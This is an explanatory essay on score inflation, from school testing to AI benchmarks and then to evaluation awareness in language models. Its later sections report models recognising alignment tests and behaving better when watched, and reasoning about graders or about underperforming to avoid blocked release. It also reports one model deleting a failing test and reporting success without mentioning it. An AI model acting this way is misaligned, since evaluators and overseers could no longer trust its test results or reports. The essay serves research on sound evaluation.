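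Reallocation means moving teaching time toward the material the test samples. Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, the test covers four, and pupils have mastered 60% of each. A teacher shifts hours to the four tested topics, where mastery rises to 80%, and mastery of the other six falls to 52%. The score rises by 20 points, but mastery of the whole subject rises by only 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 8, or 3.2 points. Pupils have learned the tested topics, so the result for each of those topics is accurate, but the score overstates their progress in the whole subject. If the other six topics had deserved less time anyway, there would be little or no inflation, and the teacher would have made a good decision. Alignment, which means matching lessons to the state's published standards, is much the same, and it inflates scores if the lessons crowd out other material that matters.

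Coaching focuses on details of the test that do not matter to the conclusion drawn from the scores. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for a Massachusetts test, which pointed out that questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers and advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who memorizes these can answer the test's questions but may still be unable to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 4 and 7, so the score is misleading even for that one topic. Some coaching is harmless, such as showing pupils how to fill in an unfamiliar answer sheet, because without it their scores might be too low.

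### Planting unfamiliar questions in the main test

Audit tests also have defects. NAEP covers only a few grades and doesn't run every year, its scale differs from the states' scales, and pupils may make less effort on it. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed the self-monitoring assessment, which puts audit items inside the main test so that pupils have the same reason to try on both kinds of item. Content audit items cover parts of the domain that the test usually omits. Style audit items put familiar material in an unfamiliar form, such as a graph that slopes downward. Form can matter a good deal. On the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, questions that copied both the mathematics and the style of an earlier question were generally easier than those that copied only the mathematics.

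Suppose a mathematics test has 40 familiar items and 10 planted ones. In the first year, pupils answer 60% of the familiar items and 52% of the planted items correctly. Three years later, the figures are 72% and 56%, gains of 12 points and 4 points. The calculation compares gains because the initial 8-point difference may only mean that the planted items are harder. If the planted items represent the domain, 4 points of the 12-point gain on familiar items reflect greater mastery and the other 8 are inflation, so one-third of the gain is real.

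That answer assumes the extra gain on familiar items is worthless, which is right for coaching but overstates inflation for reallocation. If pupils really learned the familiar material, which makes up a quarter of the domain, and the planted items represent the other three-quarters, mastery rose by 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4, or 6 points. Inflation is then 6 points instead of 8. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only ten planted items. If the gains on individual items typically vary by 6 points around their average, the estimated 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so it shows that scores are inflated but not precisely by how much.

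Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) reported the first three trials in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. They tested whether planted items would detect score inflation on mathematics tests in three grades, on which researchers had already documented it. The items detected inflation in many cases, despite what they call severe conservative biases, which made it harder to find. Planted items work only while they are unfamiliar, so the method also depends on limiting how often each question appears, which is called exposure control.

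### How much of the gap is inflation?

A gap between two tests can also arise because they measure different things. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* makes this objection to the Texas study, arguing that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test aligned with their state's curriculum than on a generic one. The objection is fair, since Texan pupils may have learned things that NAEP doesn't cover, but Klein and colleagues doubted that reading and mathematics could differ so much between Texas and the rest of the country. An audit can also understate inflation, because tricks that work on any multiple-choice test raise scores on both tests. Education Next's objection applies less to the 1991 study, because the district itself had used the audit test four years before.

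Outsiders can't check the 1991 study because it doesn't name the district or its tests. Koretz and colleagues explained that districts saw participation as a political risk, and that one withdrew weeks before testing. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Source of Lake Wobegon* criticizes the missing names and calls the evidence for inflation "less than abundant." But the case for inflation no longer depends on that one district. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007), found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

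There is also good evidence that accountability produced some real learning. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) studied No Child Left Behind, the federal law that required every state to test pupils and hold schools responsible for the results. They compared states that already had such systems with states that didn't. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations, with no clear effect on reading. Because the gain was on NAEP, inflation of the state tests can't explain it. Texas's fourth-graders also gained more than the national average on NAEP mathematics in the 1990s, though their TAAS gains were larger still. Pressure to raise scores on a test can therefore produce some real learning even when the test overstates how much pupils have improved.

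*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap, based on 628 matched pairs of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, roughly half the gap found in studies of the 1990s and early 2000s. The estimate doesn't separate score inflation from legitimate differences in content between the tests.

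Reardon and colleagues' results also show that inflated state test scores still contained some information about real progress. Suppose someone wants to estimate how much a state's true NAEP average changed over two years in the recent part of the data. Using the change on the state's own test gives a typical error of 0.087 standard deviations. Ignoring that test and assuming that every state had the average NAEP change gives an error of about 0.032. The best way to use the state test is to start from that average and adjust it by a little under a quarter of the difference between the state's reported change and other states'. This reduces the error to 0.025. The researchers could work out this adjustment only because they had NAEP results to calibrate the state test against.

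### Counterparts in model training

A lab that wants a higher score on an honesty suite has much the same choices as a school. Like a school that teaches more and better, it can train the model to be honest in a wide range of situations, most of them unlike anything in the suite. This should raise both the model's honesty and its score.

If the suite counts only false statements, the lab could instead reallocate its training budget to reducing those and neglect misleading omissions. The model may really tell fewer lies in letters to donors, just as pupils learn the tested topics, but its score will overstate how honest the model is overall.

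In coaching, the model learns patterns in the test suite, for example that a spreadsheet followed by an urgent request means it should copy the figure exactly. Using the suite's own grader as the reward is like what education researchers call teaching to the rubric. One teacher told them, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." A lab might check for coaching by writing new scenarios on the same template, with a museum in place of the charity. This would repeat the flaw in the 1991 parallel-form check, which missed the score inflation because the new questions shared the old test's design.

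Contamination, where test items get into a model's training data, is the closest counterpart to cheating in schools, though a lab can let it happen by accident. Schools have also raised their averages by keeping weak pupils out of the test, much as a lab can raise its reported score by publishing only its best checkpoint's result.

Inflation could well be worse in models than in schools. A teacher has to notice a pattern in the test before exploiting it, and may choose not to for the sake of the pupils' education, but a training algorithm can reinforce patterns that nobody at the lab has noticed. Auditing a model is easier in one respect, because evaluators can give a finished model any number of audit tests without changing its weights, whereas pupils learn from each test they take. But a model that recognizes an audit of its honesty may behave better than usual, which would make inflation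 look smaller than it is. Pupils' lack of effort on an audit test has the opposite effect.

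## What happened to AI capability benchmarks that developers optimized for?

AI researchers have audited their benchmarks the way education researchers audited state tests, by writing a second test and checking whether scores drop. The first large audits, in 2019, covered image recognition and data-science contests and found less score inflation than researchers had feared. Later audits of language models found more inflation. By then developers were using the tests differently, and some auditors no longer relied on close copies of the original test.

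### Image recognition and Kaggle contests

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. By 2019 researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade, often adjusting their models after seeing the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new tests for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, by collecting new photographs from the original sources and repeating the original labeling procedure. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

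Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models tended to lose slightly less. If a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. The top scorer fell from 82.9% on the old ImageNet test to 72.2% on the new one, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The drops were also too large to be chance, because a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point.

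ImageNet scores were therefore reliable for ranking models, but not for predicting their accuracy on slightly different photographs. The rebuilt test has the same limitation as the parallel form in the 1991 school study. It could reveal whether models were tuned to particular images, but not whether they were tuned to the kind of image ImageNet contains.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, provides a cleaner experiment. It randomly splits each contest's test data into two parts. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission, and the private part decides the winner. In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* reported that comparing scores on the two parts frequently revealed significant overfitting. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked 120 contests for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and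 found little overfitting. One contest drew 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still agreed closely. Even among the best tenth of submissions, where overfitting is most likely, the effect was typically below one percentage point.

The exceptions mostly had unusual test data. One contest's public half contained only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from just seven people. In a third, the split was not properly random.

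### A fresh copy of an arithmetic test

GSM8k is a set of grade-school math problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and for several years it was a standard test of reasoning in language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that paid workers wrote in the same style without using AI. The new problems closely resembled the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. They also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

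The models whose scores fell most did about 8 points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, as did many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost little or nothing. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, so a model with an inflated score could still have some skill.

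Leaked problems caused only part of the inflation in GSM8k scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k, on the theory that a model assigns high probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned higher probability tended only modestly toward more inflated scores. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but showed almost no inflation, while one of the most inflated models assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about correct solutions without the problems themselves. They also suggest that developers trained on similar problems or chose checkpoints by their GSM8k scores.

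### Training on the test task

A model can also gain an advantage from practicing the type of task a benchmark uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from leakage and don't regard it as misconduct. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that produces the best benchmark scores. Both practices are common, and neither adds test items to the training data.

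Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) released before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe training for benchmark tasks. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8k, a test of grade-school math. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8k. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on each test, too small to be statistically significant.

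Newer models might still have memorized MMLU's questions, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned to two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Evaluators normally score these by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the same answers as options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the listed options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there to under one point. Since the questions stayed the same, most of that lead must have come from skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

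This is a stronger check than GSM1k of what a score means, because a fresh copy in the old format would have preserved the newer models' advantage.

A newer model that scores 19 points higher on GSM8k does solve more of the problems, and someone who wants arithmetic done should prefer it. But the higher score doesn't show that its developer found a better way to build models, since an older model could catch up with some training on similar problems. Using the same method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that progress in performance per unit of computing power since November 2023 appeared about six times as large as it really was.

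### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose their adjustment as a general remedy. An evaluator trains every model on the same practice material for the task, in a sufficient amount, before comparing scores. They tested this by first training only some older models on practice material, which gave those models leads of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8k. Training all the models further on the same material removed both leads. The material need not closely resemble the test, since practice questions gathered for MMLU also evened out the scores on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag.

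"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than impose a ban, which would have been hard to enforce.

To use this remedy, the evaluator must be able to train each model, which is easy with downloadable weights but otherwise requires the developer's cooperation. The evaluator also needs enough practice material that a model that has already practiced a lot gains little from more.

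Training every model on the same material before a test helps evaluators compare what the models could do, but it is a poor way to run behavioral evaluations, which are meant to find out what the models will do. Suppose an evaluator trained every company's model on thousands of honest letters to donors before giving it the charity scenario. The models might all tell the truth, and the evaluator would have learned how easily each one can be taught to write honest letters. But the public will use the models without that extra training.

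### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Users of Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports two ways to prepare for this test, even though users write new questions every day, which ought to make preparation hard.

A few companies could enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could contribute. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. If a company entered 27 equally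 good versions with errors of that size, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Actual versions differ in quality, so picking the best one also brings some real improvement. The paper's simulation is less helpful because the summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20.

Companies could also train on data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that Arena users had asked. The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The paper's much-quoted figure of 112% is the relative increase between those two win rates, not a rise in the Arena rating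 or a measure of score inflation.

After training on Arena chat data, the model's MMLU scores stayed flat or fell slightly, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. That goes somewhat too far, because there was little reason to expect chat data to teach a model more facts. The model may have become better at answering the kind of question Arena users ask, but the gain was specific to those questions, so the rating would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of general quality. Also, 7.3% of one month's prompts reappeared word for word the next month, so not every question was new. The researchers disclose that most of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

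### When the answers are already in the model

In 2025 several research groups reported that reinforcement learning improved models' scores on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong. Most of these gains came from Qwen2.5 models on well-known tests such as MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the models' training data had included the tests.

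Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It wrote out the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. On a newer test, it completed none of the problems exactly. They then generated arithmetic problems with random numbers, which no model could have memorized, and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards made it worse.

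Part of the original gain also came from the model adjusting to the chat template, which had lowered the base model's score. The arithmetic experiment alone wouldn't prove that memory explains the rest, because long sums are a narrower task than competition mathematics, but together with the completed problems it makes a strong case. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how such training activates memorized answers inside the model. A lab can therefore get an inflated score from reinforcement learning without using the test as a reward, if the answers entered the model earlier.

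SWE-bench Verified stopped being a leading test of programming for a similar reason. The benchmark has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from public software projects. A model gets the report and the code, and the scorer checks its fix with hidden tests. OpenAI, which published the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

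OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the bug report. If the other tasks are sound, a model that fixed every bug properly without knowing what the hidden tests required would score roughly 84%, and the best published score had just reached 80.9%.

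The company also found that models knew details that the tasks didn't give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the task didn't specify and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks.

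The two faults made each other worse, because a correct fix could fail a faulty task while a memorized one passed. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score, and its account doesn't suggest that any developer deliberately trained on the benchmark. The projects and their fixes were public, and developers train on public code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed." OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

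### Familiar puzzles with private answers

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. Language models receive the grids as arrays of digits. In 2025, the nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the tests, noticed that a model's reasoning used the correct color for each digit even though the prompt never mentioned colors. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that official scores come only from tasks withheld from the public, so a model that knows the format has not necessarily seen the answers. The report still treats this familiarity as a new form of contamination.

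Developers also optimized the software around the models. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, about 15 points above the previous best, by adjusting the prompt and code it used with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

ARC Prize changed the format completely in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded, scored below 1% on it. These scores don't show how inflated the earlier ones were, because the games may be harder for models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could isolate the effect of format because they kept the same questions and changed only how they asked them.

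### Why some benchmarks held up better

Kaggle contestants learned very little from each attempt, because they submitted answers to the whole test and got back one number that didn't show which answers were right. Researchers working on ImageNet could see the labels but by convention trained on other images. Both groups used the test to choose among models, which usually distorts a score less than training on the test does, as the French-speaker example suggested. Automated searches for good training settings give similar results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of these searches, continuing to search never led to a worse choice. By contrast, a lab that uses test items as a training reward gets a score for every attempt at every item.

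Even selection can inflate scores on a small test. Someone could submit many sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test, keep those that happened to score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote to score well without knowing the subject. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that the possible gain from *i* attempts on a test of *N* items grows in proportion to √(*i*/*N*). A hundred attempts could therefore gain about 22 times as much on a 500-item test as on one with 250,000 items, roughly the size of the public half in the Kaggle contest that drew 35,247 submissions. Ordinary researchers don't cheat like this, and two features of real contests also make overfitting harder: questions with many possible answers (*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, 2019) and competing models that resemble one another (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set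 Overuse*, 2019).

The inflation also matters more when the leading models' scores are close, as on the Arena, where 17 points of luck made a difference of four places. By 2026 this was common. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart well. They also report that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

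Whether an audit finds inflated scores depends on how closely the second test copies the first. Kaggle's private halves, the rebuilt ImageNet and GSM1k were all very close copies, so their reassuring results rule out only heavy fitting to particular items. They don't show how much developers had fitted their models to the type of task. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls such tuning common, but notes that no earlier study had isolated its effect when every model in a comparison had been tuned that way.

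Careful developers now check for overlap before they train. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meaning. Such a check can find copied or reworded items, but it would probably not flag most of the 100,000 practice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, because those came from other tests. Training on those questions still raised older models' MMLU scores by about 9 points.

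## Do models learn to recognize alignment tests?

Once a model recognizes an honesty test, it can pass by doing something it was already able to do, such as writing the true figure in a letter to a donor. Recognizing an arithmetic test helps less, because the model still has to do the arithmetic.

Suppose a model lies in 20% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20% of a suite's scenarios as tests, it lies in 16% of the suite and scores 84% for honesty. If training then raises the share it recognizes to 80%, it lies in only 4% and scores 96%. The model is as dishonest in real use as it was before, and the 12-point gain comes entirely from recognizing more of the tests.

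Excluding the transcripts in which the model says it may be in a test gives an accurate result only if the model voices every suspicion. Suppose it recognizes 80 of 100 scenarios as tests but says so in only 40. The evaluator scores the other 60, finds lies in 4 of them, and reports a rate of about 7%. If all 4 lies came from the 20 scenarios the model did not recognize, the true rate is 20%. Researchers therefore distinguish voiced awareness, which appears in the model's answers or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), from unvoiced awareness, which they have to infer from the model's internal activity.

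### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In the company's automated audits, the model's score for misaligned behavior was more than 50% better than that of Claude Sonnet 4, the previous best. But the *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on testing the model, also says that Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. In one audit, a simulated user kept stating a firm political opinion and then switching to the opposite one as soon as the model replied. The third time, the model answered that people don't really change their minds like that and that it thought the user was testing it.

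How often this happened depended on the test. Such remarks or refusals appeared in about 13% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. UK AISI, which tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, counted unprompted remarks in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found clear references to testing 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. But when UK AISI directly asked the model to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 was apparently more likely than earlier models to say it suspected a test, without being much better at telling tests from real use.

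Apollo saw no strategic deception from the snapshot, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases, depending on the task. In at least some tests, though, the snapshot was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed strong awareness of being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the lack of deception.

Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to check whether recognizing a test changes how it behaves. A language model represents concepts as patterns of activity, some of which researchers can identify and weaken while the model runs. On several misalignment tests, patterns related to fake, suspicious or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most over the later part of training. The researchers chose 14 patterns that seemed related to recognizing a test, suppressed each one separately, and counted the model's misaligned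 actions.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness | Misaligned actions | Highest rate with awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The staged temptations included a chance to delete incriminating files while nobody was logging changes. Most of the 14 patterns had a smaller effect there than the table shows, from 0% to 5%. Suppressing ten random patterns just as strongly produced no misaligned actions, which makes it less likely that the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

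If suppression revealed how the model would act outside a test, awareness could explain up to about three-quarters of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the staged temptations, but only a small part of it on research sabotage. The first figure is probably too high, partly because it uses the worst of 14 results on 100 prompts, so luck inflates it. Sonnet 4 may also have behaved better because it recognized tests, and the researchers did not suppress that recognition. However, suppression may leave some recognition intact, which would lower the estimate.

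An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression than the final model, and it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the staged temptations. The final model therefore seems to have improved in ways that don't depend on awareness. These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that awareness accounts for only part of the improvement on certain tests.

Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. When its awareness of being tested was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios instead of pursuing bad aims of its own. The company suspects that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. That is less alarming than deliberate deception, but it leaves evaluators with the same problem, because the model won't get that reminder from real users.

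Anthropic gave two reasons for still considering the model generally safe. The model behaved largely the same way in tests as in pilot use, and it never voiced suspicion in many of the less obvious test scenarios. The second reason is stronger because pilot users mostly did ordinary programming, which gives the model little reason to blackmail anyone or falsify accounts. Good behavior there is only weak evidence of how it would behave in rare, high-stakes situations.

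### Was training on alignment tests to blame?

In late 2025, Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt argued that Sonnet 4.5 probably learned to game alignment evaluations by being trained on them. Their post, *Sonnet 4.5's eval gaming seriously undermines alignment evals, and this seems caused by training on alignment evals*, starts from Anthropic's own results: Sonnet 4.5 mentions testing much more than Sonnet 4 did, and this seems to make it appear better behaved.

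Anthropic's account of the training gives their causal claim some support. Voiced awareness and the internal patterns both increased during training. Researchers searched the training transcripts and found that remarks about being tested appeared mainly in scenarios about high-stakes alignment problems. Anthropic did not have a complete explanation, but expected a connection with its decision to train on more behaviors broadly similar to some of those it tested. The staged temptations in the table also closely resembled scenarios from training. This is practice with look-alikes, which is milder than training on the test items themselves.

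Training on alignment tests could teach a model to recognize the tests rather than to be honest. A model that is careful only when a convenient spreadsheet, a pressing deadline and a reason to lie appear together earns the same reward in training as an honest model. The two behave differently only in situations that don't resemble the training scenarios.

OpenAI's o3 model showed a similar rise in awareness without any such practice. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya follow o3 through a period of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities, came before any safety training, and contained no alignment scenarios. The rate at which o3 voiced awareness of being in an alignment test during such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests the rate stayed at zero, so the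 model had not just started saying this everywhere. As with Sonnet 4.5, its ability to tell tests from real use when asked did not improve significantly.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya consider this part of metagaming, their term for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Metagaming increased on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because in one scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

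Incentives also mattered. In another scenario, o3 learned that it was taking a test and that scoring above a certain level would stop its release. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training in this version, but not in one where scoring *below* that level would stop the release, which gave it no reason to underperform.

Unlike Sonnet 4.5, o3 did not behave better as it became more aware of being tested, and its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high in many of the alignment tests. A model can recognize a test and still misjudge what the grader wants, for example by concluding that it will be rewarded for following a dangerous instruction. Experiments on o3's internals also gave less clear results than Anthropic's. Schoen and Nitishinskaya pushed the model toward "test" and toward "real use," and in some cases both directions removed misaligned actions.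 They took this as a sign that the difference between test and real use is the wrong concept, at least for this model. By contrast, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, describes a simple pattern in which removing awareness increases covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduces it.

The o3 study shows that a model can become test-aware without training on alignment tests. It doesn't rule out an effect of Anthropic's alignment scenarios on Sonnet 4.5, a different model with different training. Both kinds of training could contribute. Any training with a grader rewards a model for working out what the grader checks, and alignment scenarios may then teach it that the grader rewards restraint in certain scenes. That would explain why test awareness was associated with good behavior in Sonnet 4.5 but not in o3. Testing this explanation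 would take two training runs that differ only in whether they include alignment scenarios. If it is right, keeping a test suite out of training would still help, but the model might recognize the suite anyway.

Later alignment training changed o3 unevenly. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the scenario where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the improvement in the log scenario is hard to interpret, because OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Training directly against scheming raises the same doubt, since *Can you just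 train models not to scheme?* reports that it cut scheming in o3 and o4-mini by a factor of 30 while situational awareness increased.

### Awareness that models don't voice

Sonnet 4.5's successors mentioned tests less often. In the sabotage scenarios that Souly and colleagues ran for UK AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.5 could still recognize tests. When the researchers showed the models transcripts and asked which came from tests, it did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 in some settings.

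One possible explanation is that the developer had penalized the model for voicing suspicion. Anthropic is unlikely to have done this directly, because its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 states that, as before, the company did not train on the chain of thought. Rewards for the final answers could still have affected the reasoning that led to them.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. Its voiced awareness was lower again, but Anthropic warned that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz suggests that voiced awareness should peak when a model is clever enough to notice a test but not clever enough to keep quiet about it. If so, a low rate after the peak would not be reassuring. This is hard to test from the voiced rate alone, because the rate would also fall if a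 model stopped noticing tests.

Anthropic directly measured unvoiced test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, which it opened only to selected partners in April 2026. It used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that 83.0% of the model's turns in automated audits showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some awareness, which the model usually did not voice. The researchers had already removed scenarios that mentioned testing. In one remaining scenario, a simulated bank customer's questions hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model offered crisis resources and reasoned about the customer as a person in distress, while the tool described its internal activity as that of an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric."

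The 7.6% is a share of turns, so it can't be compared directly with the 13% of transcripts for Sonnet 4.5. About 29% of separate conversations contained some unvoiced awareness. In a sample of 2,700 turns from Anthropic's programming work, the tool found awareness in only seven, or roughly 0.3%. This suggests that the tool was responding to something about the audits, though programming work is also much less dramatic than most audits. A second detection method agreed only weakly with the tool, so the tool's figures are rough.

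Suppressing an early version of Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested made it somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. As with Sonnet 4.5, awareness explained some of the good behavior, but probably not most of it.

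Thinking about a grader doesn't always improve behavior, however. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model's written reasoning never mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions of its hidden thoughts did for about a tenth of the text, including a worry about being penalized for deleting tests. Anthropic did not check whether these thoughts affected the model's behavior.

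By May 2026 the trend in voiced awareness was less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how graders will score the output, both with only modest effects on behavior. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that the model voiced more awareness than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview on Anthropic's main measure, while Petri results suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That is a good reason to want judges from other model families, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

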